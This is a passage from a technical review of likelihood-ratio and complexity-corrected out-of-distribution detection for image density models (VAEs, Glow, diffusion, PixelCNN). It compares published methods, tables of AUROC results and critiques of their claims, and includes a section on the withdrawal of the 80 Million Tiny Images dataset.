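In *Resultant*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) try to stop the correction from rewarding complex outliers by treating an image as suspicious if it is either simpler or more complex than a typical inlier.

They measure complexity with singular value decomposition, which represents an image as a sum of simple patterns in order of importance. Let n be the number of patterns needed to reconstruct x to a fixed accuracy, and let n₀ be a reference number for the in-distribution data. The complexity term is

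- c(x) = n/n₀ if n is below n₀;
- c(x) = 2 − n/n₀ if n is n₀ or more.

The term c(x) peaks at 1 when n equals n₀ and falls on either side. The detector adds a multiple of c(x) to log p_in(x) and flags x as OOD if the total is low. The multiplier is set so that the average size of the correction matches the average log-likelihood of the training data under a slightly modified VAE. An image twice as complex as the reference gets no correction, whereas S would give it a larger correction than a typical inlier.

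With a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC for SVHN from 0.249 to 0.878, while the AUROC for the reverse pair stayed at 0.999. For Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, the AUROC was only 0.341, compared with 0.235 for likelihood alone. The full *Resultant* method, which also replaces the VAE's standard distribution over hidden variables with one fitted to the training data, reached 0.992 on that pair.

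Li, Wang and colleagues argue that the correction never reduces the gap between the mean scores of inliers and outliers if inliers have the higher average c(x). They say the penalty for complex inputs ensures that inliers do, but this is not always true. Suppose that n₀ is 20, half the inliers need 10 patterns and the other half 30, and every outlier needs 20. The inliers then have a c(x) of 0.5 and the outliers 1, so the correction favours the outliers. The method works best when all inliers are about equally complex. It also departs from Serrà and colleagues' idea, since c(x) is not a code length and does not correspond to any compressed file.

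### Diffusion models without a compressor

*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Goodier and Campbell, 2023) corrects for complexity using the in-distribution model itself. A diffusion model is a network trained to predict the noise added to an image at each of many steps, here 1,000. The average prediction error over all the steps bounds the negative log-likelihood, up to constants and weights.

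With only a little noise, nearly the whole image is still visible, so the network's error depends mainly on fine detail. Noise is easier to detect on a plain background than on a textured one, so simple images have low errors at this noise level whether or not they are familiar. Heavy noise leaves little more than the overall shape, and the network has to rely on what it learned about the training data. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST had lower error on MNIST digits than on clothing at low noise levels, but the order reversed at higher ones.

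Goodier and Campbell therefore use the low-noise error as the reference. Let E(k) be the weighted average error over steps 0 to k, and T the total number of steps. Their score, the complexity corrected likelihood ratio, is

CCLR(x) = E(k) − E(T).

A low value marks x as OOD. A simple image has a small E(k) and a smaller E(T), so the effect of simplicity partly cancels. A familiar image should have a comparatively low error at high noise levels, which lowers E(T) and raises the score. The weights rise from 0.5 at the lowest noise level to 1.5 at the highest, to further reduce the influence of fine detail.

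This is a likelihood ratio only by analogy. E(k) covers only some of the steps, and the method uses absolute errors instead of the squared errors in the standard bound, so neither term is the logarithm of a normalised density. A lossless compressor is easier to justify as a reference density because, by Kraft's inequality, its code lengths correspond to probabilities that sum to at most one, though it may work less well for detection.

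Goodier and Campbell tested 1,000 held-out images from each dataset. The table gives AUROCs for the full error E(T) and for the ratio at several cut-offs.

| Score | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Full error, no reference | 0.784 | 0.941 |
| CCLR, k = T/2 | 0.985 | 0.964 |
| CCLR, k = T/3 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| CCLR, k = T/10 | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| CCLR, k = T/20 | 1.000 | 0.947 |

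The cut-off hardly matters, which is a clear advantage over choosing an image format. The improvement is large on MNIST, but SVHN left little room for one because the full error already scored 0.941. Goodier and Campbell call that score surprisingly good, and it is hard to reconcile with their plots. For the model trained on CIFAR-10, the plots show a lower average error on SVHN than on CIFAR-10 at every noise level. If a high error marks an outlier, as it should, that pattern suggests an AUROC below 0.5. An unreported change of sign or a difference between the plotted and scored errors might explain the discrepancy. Until someone resolves it, the SVHN results are weak evidence for the method.

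They also report AUROCs only for the two pairs on which likelihood usually fails. Results on the reverse pairs would show whether subtracting the low-noise error worsens a detector that already works, as subtracting the PNG size can.

### File sizes in detecting memorised images

*Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) uses compressed file size for a related task, testing whether a generative model has memorised a particular image. Rectified flow is a type of generative model closely related to flow matching. The test statistic depends on the image's complexity as well as on memorisation, so the method divides the statistic by size^β, where size is the image's compressed file size. The method uses JPEG compression because β = 1 then fits every dataset in the paper.

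This differs from S, which always subtracts the file size with a weight of one. The fixed weight makes S a likelihood ratio, but it is not guaranteed to remove the influence of complexity from an imperfect model. Fitting the weight to in-distribution data might remove more of that influence, but it would add another setting, and S could no longer be interpreted as a ratio of densities. The 2026 paper does not test its correction on OOD detection. It also describes the compressed size as an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, which is true for lossless formats but not for ordinary JPEG, because JPEG discards information needed to restore the original image exactly.

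## Reference models trained on a broader dataset

PNG and FLIF encode every image with rules that engineers wrote in advance. Schirrmeister and colleagues learned the reference from data, by training a second density model on a much broader collection of images than the in-distribution dataset. They used 80 Million Tiny Images (Tiny Images for short), a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs from internet search engines. This reference model should fit what natural images have in common, so that dividing by its likelihood leaves what is particular to the in-distribution dataset.

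### The domain prior and model bias

The method rests on the hypothesis that low-level regularities common to all natural images dominate the likelihood. Schirrmeister and colleagues call these regularities the domain prior. The model's architecture affects how strongly they dominate, an effect called model bias. Convolutional networks process images with small filters, so they favour local patterns whatever dataset they are trained on.

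To test this, they trained Glow models separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny Images. The models ranked images by likelihood in almost the same order, with a rank correlation above 0.96 for every pair. Models of CIFAR-10 and SVHN both give house numbers higher likelihoods than photographs, so likelihood can detect photographs as out-of-distribution under the SVHN model but fails to detect house numbers under the CIFAR-10 model.

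These rankings depend on very local information. Schirrmeister and colleagues measured how much each pixel differs from the average of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood, estimated how common each difference is, and summed the log-probabilities over the image. Even this simple score had a rank correlation above 0.83 with Glow's likelihood. They also trained small Glow models that split an image into sixteen 8-by-8 patches and treat the patches as independent. These models cannot capture shapes wider than eight pixels, but their likelihoods correlated above 0.95 with those of the full network.

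Another experiment separated what an image shows from its low-level statistics. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Schirrmeister and colleagues combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of a second. The result looks like the second image, but its likelihood correlated above 0.8 with the likelihood of the first and below 0.05 with that of the second.

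This is good evidence that the objects in a picture hardly affect its likelihood. It is weaker evidence about which low-level property affects it, because the amplitudes determine contrast as well as smoothness. The results also fit the complexity explanation of Serrà and colleagues, since PNG compression relies on much the same regularities.

Schirrmeister and colleagues tested the more distinctive part of the hypothesis, model bias, with a fully connected Glow, in which each layer combines values from the whole image. Trained on Fashion-MNIST, it fitted the clothing much worse than the convolutional version, at 4.8 bits per dimension against 2.9, but detected MNIST digits far better, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.15. The rank correlation between fully connected models trained on the two datasets was −0.2, compared with 0.85 for convolutional models. The fully connected network also had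 a quarter as many processing steps and left some layers at their random starting values, so connectivity may not explain the whole difference.

### One reference for many datasets

The method treats image datasets as a hierarchy. Pictures of aeroplanes are a special case of CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 is a special case of natural images.

1. Train a reference on the broad dataset. Schirrmeister and colleagues used a random million of the Tiny Images.
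2. Copy the reference and continue training the copy on the in-distribution data, which gives p_in.
3. Flag an input if its LLR is low.

The same reference model can be used for any narrower dataset, whereas the method of Ren and colleagues requires a new background model for each one. Fine-tuning the reference model also shortens training. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the fine-tuned models exceeded the final likelihoods of models trained from scratch in less than a fifth of the epochs.

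Fine-tuning also seems to make the two models' errors more alike, and a shared starting point probably helps those errors cancel in the ratio. As a control, Schirrmeister and colleagues trained a Glow on CIFAR-100 alone for twice the usual time. The model that started from Tiny Images still detected outliers about 6 per cent better, so longer training does not explain the whole benefit.

The LLR is small after this cancellation. The reference model encodes CIFAR-10 images at 3.41 bits per dimension, and the fine-tuned model at 3.36. Over an image's 3,072 values, the difference is about 150 bits out of about 10,300. For models fine-tuned on SVHN, the difference is about 860 bits. These small differences were enough to raise the AUROC from 0.088 to 0.939 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.517 to 0.668 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

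Even an LLR of 150 bits is too large to come from the true densities. CIFAR-10's 60,000 images come from Tiny Images, where they make up about one image in 1,300. If a fraction α of the broad data comes from the in-distribution source, the true broad density is at least α times the true in-distribution density everywhere, so the true LLR cannot exceed log₂(1/α) bits, or about 10 bits here. The other 140 bits must arise because a network that has to fit every kind of photograph fits CIFAR-10 less well than a specialised one, so the LLR mostly reflects the difference in fit between two imperfect networks.

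The likelihood ratio still reflects some low-level information. Schirrmeister and colleagues scored 120,000 of the Tiny Images with the CIFAR-10 models. The twelve images with the highest plain likelihood were each a single colour. The twelve with the highest LLR included birds and aeroplanes, which are CIFAR-10 categories, but most were simple and many were blue.

The method also helped somewhat on magnetic resonance scans of the brain, in a test where one type of scan was in-distribution and three other types were OOD. Likelihood alone scored 0.533, and the ratio to the Tiny Images reference scored 0.683, even though that reference was trained on photographs. A reference trained on all four types of scan raised the score to 0.783. Because its training data included the OOD types, this score does not show how well the method would detect an unexpected type.

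### Outlier exposure and the outlier loss

One can also train the in-distribution model to give low likelihoods to other images, rather than only high likelihoods to its own data. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) introduced this idea for both classifiers and density models. Outlier exposure adds a second term to the training loss, computed on an auxiliary dataset that should not overlap with the test outliers. For a classifier, this term is smallest when the predicted probabilities for an auxiliary image are spread evenly over the classes.

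For density models, the extra term is a margin loss,

max{0, N − log p_in(x) + log p_in(x_g)},

where x is a training image, x_g an auxiliary image and N the number of pixels. The loss is zero only when the log-likelihood of x exceeds that of x_g by at least one unit per pixel. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a PixelCNN++ in this way for two epochs, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and Tiny Images as the auxiliary set. The AUROC rose from 0.158 to 0.758 on SVHN and from 0.524 to 0.685 on CIFAR-100.

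Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced the margin with a loss based on the likelihood ratio:

L = −λ log σ( [log p_ref(x_g) − log p_in(x_g)] / T ).

- x_g is an image from the broad dataset. Inliers do not enter this term, because the ordinary likelihood loss already covers them.
- The difference in square brackets is the LLR of x_g with its sign reversed. It is positive if the reference gives x_g a higher density than the in-distribution model does.
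- σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) converts the difference into a probability that x_g came from the broad dataset.
- T, the temperature, is 1,000. The log-likelihoods of whole images can differ by thousands, where σ would be practically 0 or 1 and the loss would barely respond to changes. Dividing by T prevents this.
- λ, the weight of the term relative to the ordinary loss, is 6,000.

If the two models give x_g the same density, L is 6,000 × log 2, or about 4,160. L falls to about 1,880 if the reference's log-likelihood is higher by 1,000, and to about 40 if it is higher by 5,000. Training therefore keeps widening the gap between the models' log-likelihoods on broad images long after the ratio has the right sign. Schirrmeister and colleagues chose T and λ in a brief manual search on CIFAR-10, and the same values worked for PixelCNN++.

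The table gives AUROCs for Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, with and without the added losses.

| Added loss | Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Likelihood | 0.088 | 0.517 | 0.693 |
| None | LLR | 0.939 | 0.668 | 0.892 |
| Margin loss | Likelihood | 0.842 | 0.723 | 0.820 |
| Margin loss | LLR | 0.965 | 0.711 | 0.757 |
| Outlier loss | Likelihood | 0.955 | 0.849 | 0.949 |
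| Outlier loss | LLR | 0.986 | 0.845 | 0.941 |

The outlier loss raised the LLR's score from 0.939 to 0.986 on SVHN and from 0.668 to 0.845 on CIFAR-100. It beat the margin loss in every column, and training with it was more stable. But after training with the outlier loss, dividing by the reference likelihood added little. Likelihood alone did slightly better than the LLR on CIFAR-100 and LSUN and only a little worse on SVHN. The reference model is still needed during training because p_ref appears in the loss.

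The loss can also worsen detection. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, it lowered the LLR's AUROC on SVHN from 0.874 to 0.822. CIFAR-100 is more varied than CIFAR-10 and more like Tiny Images, so training with the loss may have lowered the likelihoods of images that resemble the inliers.

In another variant, Schirrmeister and colleagues also trained the reference model to give low likelihoods to in-distribution images. This raised the CIFAR-10 scores to 0.990 on SVHN and 0.868 on CIFAR-100. However, each in-distribution dataset then needs its own reference model.

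### Glow's last scale

Schirrmeister and colleagues also offer a score for cases where no suitable broad dataset exists. Glow processes an image in three stages, called scales. Half of the 3,072 values leave the network after the first scale as a vector z₁. Half of the remaining 1,536 leave after the second as z₂. The last 768 values, h₂, pass through the third scale and become z₃. The log-likelihood is a sum of one contribution per scale, and the score is the last of these:

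c₃(x) = log p(z₃) + log |det ∂z₃/∂h₂|.

This is the log-density of h₂, a compact internal description of the image. A low value marks x as OOD.

The first two scales mostly encode texture, and the last encodes overall shape. When Schirrmeister and colleagues combined z₁ and z₂ from a house number with z₃ from a CIFAR-10 photograph and ran Glow backwards, the resulting picture showed the object from the photograph. The last scale is also much more specific to the training data. The correlation of c₃ between models trained on different datasets averaged 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the full likelihood.

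With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, c₃ scored 0.929 on SVHN, close to the ratio's 0.939. It did worse than the ratio on CIFAR-100 (0.600) and LSUN (0.828). Adding the outlier loss raised its scores to 0.964 on SVHN, 0.854 on CIFAR-100 and 0.951 on LSUN, but that loss also requires the broad dataset.

On the brain scans, c₃ scored only 0.592. Schirrmeister and colleagues had expected a weak result because the different types of scan show the same objects. c₃ also requires a model with separate scales. Because it uses a single density, it has no second determinant to cancel the coordinate effect that Le Lan and Dinh describe.

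### Is a broad dataset outlier data by another name?

Tiny Images can represent either natural images in general or the outliers that the detector will meet. Zhang and Wischik take the second view and class the method with outlier exposure. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) likewise lists the general distribution among the proxies for OOD data. The formula is the same on either view, but if Tiny Images is a sample of outliers, the method should work best on test data that resemble it. If the reference model instead represents the domain prior, the method should work on any natural image, provided that the model's errors match those of p_in.

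The ordinary ratio behaves more like a model of the domain prior. It scored 0.939 on SVHN, although Tiny Images is not a house-number dataset, and it helped somewhat even on brain scans. Using reference data that resembled the outliers was also not enough by itself, since a PixelCNN++ trained on Tiny Images was a poor reference for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

The objection is much stronger for the outlier loss, which explicitly uses Tiny Images as examples of what to reject. This loss improved the LLR by far the most on CIFAR-100. Both CIFAR datasets overlap with Tiny Images, and although Hendrycks and colleagues removed the shared images before training, many similar pictures from the same source remained. Good detection of CIFAR-100 may therefore come mainly from training on similar images as outliers.

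Schirrmeister and colleagues tested this directly by training a Wide-ResNet, a common type of image classifier, to distinguish in-distribution images from Tiny Images. They used no density model. The table compares the classifier's AUROCs with those of the LLR after training with the outlier loss.

| Trained on | Tested against | Classifier | LLR with outlier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.93 | 0.986 |
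| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.89 | 0.845 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.93 | 0.941 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.73 | 0.822 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.70 | 0.598 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.89 | 0.824 |

The classifier did better than the density models on the near-OOD pairs in both directions. Tiny Images represents these outliers well, and for them density models seem to add nothing beyond what a sample of outliers provides. The density models did better on house numbers, so they do add something there.

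### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

The classifier differs from the likelihood ratio only in how it computes its score. As with the "clean or perturbed" classifier of Ren and colleagues, its ideal odds for an image x are p(x)/r(x) times a constant, where p is the density of the inliers and r is the density of its training outliers. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove that the ideal classifier therefore ranks inputs in exactly the same order as p/r, whatever the share of inliers in its training data. Plain likelihood implicitly uses a uniform reference, so it corresponds to a classifier trained against uniform noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect such a classifier to learn much about other photographs.

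The equivalence holds only for ideal solutions. A real classifier can reach a low training loss using any cue that separates its two training sets, which probably explains why Ren and colleagues' classifier failed on MNIST digits. Similarly, when Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy images as auxiliary outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before.

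Real auxiliary images work better, provided they are varied. Exposing a CIFAR-100 classifier to the ten categories of CIFAR-10 hardly helped. Hendrycks and colleagues varied the number of CIFAR-100 categories used as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The area under the precision–recall curve, another measure of detection for which higher is better, was 78.5 per cent with ten categories, 85.1 with thirty and 85.3 with fifty. The number of images mattered less, and 50,000 of the Tiny Images did almost as well as a much larger sample.

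The auxiliary images do not have to resemble the test outliers, which counts against the simplest form of the objection. For example, a classifier of house numbers became better at detecting emojis as outliers after exposure to Tiny Images.

When class labels are available, outlier exposure combines the ratio with a second source of information. Let q(x) be the ideal probability that x is an inlier, K the number of classes and m(x) the highest class probability for x if it is an inlier. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the ideal network's confidence is

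q(x) · [m(x) − 1/K] + 1/K.

An input therefore gets high confidence only if it resembles the inliers more than it resembles the auxiliary data and clearly belongs to one class. This can help with near-OOD images, which may look like inliers overall but fit no class well. In the comparison by Schirrmeister and colleagues, outlier exposure with labels scored 0.933 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, higher than any of their density models. Their own method scored at most 0.885 on this pair when given class labels.

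A recent application is self-driving cars, which need to find unknown objects within a scene. In *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) estimate a ratio for every part of an image. They cut objects out of COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, and paste them at random into street scenes from Cityscapes. A pre-trained vision network, which they leave unchanged, converts each 14-by-14 patch into 1,024 features. A small classifier then estimates the probability P that the features belong to a pasted object, which gives an estimated ratio of P/(1 − P). The outlier density is in the numerator, so a high value marks a region as OOD.

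Pasted objects are only a rough substitute for real obstacles, and Hölle and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier was too confident about features unlike any in its training data. They therefore train the network to output two non-negative amounts of evidence, e_out and e_in, and use the ratio

(e_out + 1) / (e_in + 1).

With little evidence for either, the ratio stays near 1.

The example used to illustrate the problem, with inliers from N(−0.4, 1) and outliers from N(0.4, 1), does not really show an error. The true log-ratio is 0.8x, so an input at x = 6 has a 99 per cent chance of being an outlier, and a classifier should be confident there even if it has seen no data nearby.

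The benchmark results are more convincing. At a threshold that caught 95 per cent of unknown pixels, the ordinary classifier wrongly flagged an average of 4.41 per cent of familiar pixels across five sets of road scenes, while the evidence-based version flagged 2.50 per cent. False alarms fell most, from 6.63 to 1.20 per cent, on a set of real obstacles such as boxes and pallets, which differ most from the pasted objects.

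Hölle and colleagues describe 2.50 per cent as the lowest average among current methods, but the results in their table make this doubtful. UNO, a rival method that used more training data, has results on four of the five sets. These average 2.40 per cent, not the 3.52 listed in the table, while the evidence-based method averages 2.83 per cent on the same four sets.

### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

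The dataset behind most of these results, 80 Million Tiny Images, is no longer officially available. Its creators at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and New York University took it offline around the start of July 2020. An audit by Abeba Birhane, then a doctoral student in Dublin, had found racist and misogynistic labels in it, according to Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020). The dataset also contained pornographic pictures taken without consent, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*.

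The dataset's creators apologized and blamed an automated process that had taken its search terms from WordNet, a database of English words (The Next Web, 2020). They judged the collection too large, and the pictures too small, to check by hand. They also asked researchers to delete their copies, so anyone who complies cannot repeat the original experiments exactly.

Researchers have since used other collections, such as COCO for road scenes. For small images, Bitterwolf and colleagues used OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, but also tested the old dataset to compare with earlier work. The table gives the percentage of OOD images that their detectors accepted at a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, so lower is better.

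| Detector | SVHN | LSUN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of an ordinary classifier | 47.87 | 50.00 | 76.00 | 60.43 |
| Classifier of CIFAR-10 against OpenImages | 6.21 | 0.00 | 8.68 | 83.79 |
| Outlier exposure with OpenImages | 9.58 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 54.05 |

OpenImages works well as a replacement for Tiny Images when the outliers are distant. But the classifier that estimates the ratio accepted 84 per cent of CIFAR-100 outliers, more than a classifier trained without auxiliary data. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spreads, this would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.68, whereas Schirrmeister and colleagues obtained 0.89 with Tiny Images. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, the same kind of classifier accepted 96.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, while random guessing would accept 95 per cent.

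The two groups used different networks and training procedures, which may explain some of the difference. But the drop occurs on outliers from the same source as Tiny Images, as we would expect if the objection is right. The 0.89 on CIFAR-100 probably depended a good deal on that overlap.

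## Other references: refitted, partial and pre-trained models

A broad dataset can become unavailable, as Tiny Images did, or overlap with the outliers used for testing. Several methods avoid assembling one. Some compare two likelihood estimates from a single model, some fit a cruder model to the same training data, and one uses a large pre-trained model.

### Likelihood regret

A VAE consists of two networks. The encoder takes an image x and outputs a Gaussian distribution q(z|x) over the hidden variables z that might have produced it. The decoder gives the probability p(x|z) of the image for any particular z. Training maximises a lower bound on log p(x),

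L(x) = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where p(z) is a standard Gaussian. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises hidden variables that would be unusual under p(z).

The encoder learns one rule for all images, and that rule may work badly on an image unlike the training data. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, measure how badly. They keep the decoder fixed, retrain the encoder on the single test image, and compute

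LR(x) = L(x; refitted encoder) − L(x; original encoder).

A high value marks x as OOD. The idea resembles ROSE, which estimates how much a whole model would have to change to accommodate x, but here only the encoder changes.

The bound L(x) falls short of log p(x) by exactly KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)), where p(z|x) is the true distribution of the hidden variables given the image. The decoder is the same in both terms, so log p(x) is too, and it cancels:

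LR(x) = KL(q_original ‖ p(z|x)) − KL(q_refitted ‖ p(z|x)).

The score therefore measures the encoder's error on x and does not depend directly on how probable x is. Both of its terms are bounds on the same likelihood under the same decoder, although Xiao and colleagues interpret the score as a log-likelihood ratio. There is no separate reference density, so the Neyman–Pearson lemma does not apply.

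The score also depends on the bounds being loose. The algorithm computes both terms with a tighter bound that averages over several samples of z. With enough samples, both terms would converge to log p(x), and the score would shrink to zero for every image.

The table gives AUROCs for plain likelihood and for two versions of the score.

| Trained on | Tested against | Likelihood | Regret, encoder refitted | Regret, encoder and decoder refitted |
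|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.201 | 0.988 | 0.124 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.195 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.465 | 0.714 | 0.488 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.468 |
| CIFAR-10 | Single-colour images | 0.258 | 0.974 | 0.322 |

Refitting the decoder as well makes the method fail on most of these pairs. A refitted decoder can fit any single image, familiar or not, whereas refitting only the encoder limits the model to images that the fixed decoder can produce.

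The premise is weakest when the original encoder already handles the outliers well. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this happens with CelebA and LSUN, whose textures resemble those of CIFAR-10. The score can also do worse than likelihood where likelihood works, as with a VAE trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10 (0.924, compared with 0.982 for likelihood). Quadrupling the number of channels lowered the SVHN result from 0.875 to 0.790, probably because the larger VAE overfitted its training images and so had a higher regret on new inliers.

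Each test image requires two likelihood estimates and 100 optimisation steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. Xiao and colleagues report an average of less than 0.3 seconds per image and about 0.3 seconds per likelihood estimate. The first figure probably covers only the refitting, since the algorithm needs two estimates per image. One can also adjust the means and variances of q(z|x) directly, without retraining the encoder. With 300 steps, this version scored 0.843 on SVHN.

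### Bounds from different layers

In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) also compare two bounds from one VAE, but without retraining for each input. A hierarchical VAE has several layers of hidden variables, z₁ to z_L. To generate an image, it draws the top layer z_L, then each lower layer given the one above, and finally the image. The lower layers are larger and hold most of the fine detail. In the Fashion-MNIST model, the bottom layer has 1,568 values and the top layer has eight.

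Normally the encoder infers every layer from the image. In the second bound, L^{>k}, the encoder supplies only the layers above k, and the model draws the lower k layers from its own predictions. The score is

LLR^{>k}(x) = L(x) − L^{>k}(x),

and a high value marks x as OOD. The sign is the reverse of the usual LLR because the reference has a different role. In the methods of earlier sections, the reference is meant to capture what inliers and outliers have in common. Here it depends on the upper layers, which hold content specific to the training data, so it should fit outliers especially badly.

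Reconstructions by Havtorn and colleagues illustrate the principle. When they rebuilt a CelebA face with sunglasses from higher and higher layers, the sunglasses turned into ordinary glasses and then disappeared. When a model trained on clothing rebuilds a digit, the result looks like the digit if all the layers are used, but more and more like clothing if only the upper layers are used.

The average code lengths show the same effect. Under the model of Fashion-MNIST, clothing takes 0.420 bits per dimension with the full bound and 0.476 with L^{>1}. Digits take 0.317 and 0.601. The digits have the higher likelihood, but they lose about 220 bits per image when the encoder no longer supplies the bottom layer, whereas clothing loses about 44. (These figures are low because the model was trained on black-and-white versions of the images.)

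As with likelihood regret, log p(x) cancels and leaves a difference between two KL divergences, one for each bound. Tightening the full bound drives its divergence towards zero, so only the other, useful divergence remains. Using 250 samples of the hidden variables instead of one raised the AUROC for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST from 0.964 to 0.984, compared with 0.268 for likelihood. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the ratio scored 0.811 with a four-layer model and 0.891 with BIVA, a more powerful ten-layer model.

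Havtorn and colleagues call the method fully unsupervised, but these results use whichever k gave the highest AUROC for each outlier dataset, and the choice of k matters a great deal. The table gives the average LLR^{>k} for the ten-layer model in bits per dimension, calculated from the published bounds.

| k | CIFAR-10 (in-distribution) | SVHN (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.28 | 4.27 |
| 2 | 16.24 | 22.75 |
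| 3 | 33.84 | 56.65 |

At k = 1, images of house numbers score as more familiar on average than images from the training source. When no outliers are known in advance, Havtorn and colleagues propose computing the score at every k and flagging an input if any of its scores is unusual for in-distribution data. Their reported AUROCs do not measure how well this rule works, and checking several scores raises the false-alarm rate unless the thresholds are adjusted for this.

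Havtorn and colleagues acknowledge that the premise fails if outliers differ from inliers only in low-level detail. Unusual inliers are probably a problem too, since a face with sunglasses also loses detail when rebuilt from the upper layers. The ratio can also do worse than likelihood where likelihood already works. For a model trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.992 with likelihood and 0.939 with the ratio.

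Li and colleagues argue in *Resultant* that the formula does not guarantee that the ratio will detect outliers as well as plain likelihood does. Their derivation treats a high LLR^{>k} as a sign of an inlier, when it should indicate an outlier, but their conclusion still holds after the sign is corrected. Let G be the mean of L for inliers minus its mean for outliers, and G_k the same difference for L^{>k}. With the sign corrected, the ratio separates the means by G_k − G. Subtracting G widens this gap when likelihood ranks the two datasets in the wrong order, because G is then negative, and narrows it when likelihood ranks them correctly.

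Evaluating every k takes L − 1 forward passes through the encoder and decoder, or two for a three-layer model and nine for a ten-layer one. Using many samples of the hidden variables adds to this. But the detector can process images in batches, which is harder with likelihood regret because each image needs its own optimisation.

Signal in the Noise (2026) also tests hidden variables, but without a second likelihood. Bomatter and colleagues run their flow-matching model backwards to turn an image into a noise vector. If the model is accurate, an in-distribution image gives a vector whose values look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. One statistic checks whether the values have the right distribution, and another checks for correlations between them. The detector flags an image if either statistic is extreme compared with held-out inliers. The method needs neither a reference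 model nor retraining at test time, and the checks add negligible computation to running the flow. An outlier can still pass both checks, since they cover only some of the ways a vector can differ from Gaussian noise.

### A reference restricted to nearby pixels

Schirrmeister and colleagues argued that local patterns shared by all natural images dominate the likelihood. If so, a model that can learn nothing else should make a good reference, even without a broader dataset. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, built one. (They are a different group from Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath.)

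Their full model is an ordinary PixelCNN. The local model predicts each pixel only from earlier ones within h rows above and h columns to either side. They set h to 3, so each prediction depends on at most 24 neighbouring pixels. Samples from this model have plausible texture but show nothing recognisable. Both models train on the same in-distribution images, and the score is

LLR(x) = log p_full(x) − log p_local(x),

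with a low value marking x as OOD. Local texture should cancel and leave the larger structures that only the full model can learn.

The table gives average code lengths in bits per dimension, along with the AUROCs for the outlier datasets.

| Trained on | Scored on | Full model | Local model | Saving by full model | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 | 0.11 | – | – |
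| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 | −0.01 | 0.074 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 | 0.13 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0.00 | 0.113 | 0.969 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 | 0.02 | 0.602 | 0.949 |

These results closely match what the premise predicts. Compared with the local model, the full model saves about 400 bits on a CIFAR-10 photograph, about 60 on a face and none on a house number, so what it learned beyond local texture helps mainly on images from its own source. The local model comes within 0.13 bits per dimension of the full one on every dataset in the table, which is also good evidence that local patterns dominate.

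The result on CelebA is especially useful because faces are about as complex as CIFAR-10 photographs, so correcting for complexity helps little. Zhang and colleagues found that FLIF compresses CIFAR-10 to 4.19 bits per dimension and CelebA to 4.44. The PixelCNN uses 1.07 fewer bits per dimension than FLIF on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 fewer on CelebA, so a ratio to FLIF would rank the faces as slightly more familiar than the inliers on average. A local model trained on CIFAR-10 compresses faces much better than FLIF does, so using it as the reference corrects the ranking.

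The user has to choose the horizon h. If h is large enough to cover the whole image, the two models are the same and the ratio is constant. Zhang and colleagues measured code lengths on greyscale images for h from 1 to 5. From these figures, the difference in average saving between clothing and digits is 0.35 bits per dimension at h = 1, 0.12 at h = 3 and 0.09 at h = 5. The shortest horizon therefore separates the averages most, though it may also spread out the individual scores.

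They describe p_full/p_local as the unnormalised likelihood of a "non-local model" and consider this an advantage over earlier ratios, which in their view have no such interpretation. The advantage is slight, because on a finite set of images the ratio of p_in to any positive reference becomes a probability distribution after rescaling, so every method in this family could be interpreted similarly.

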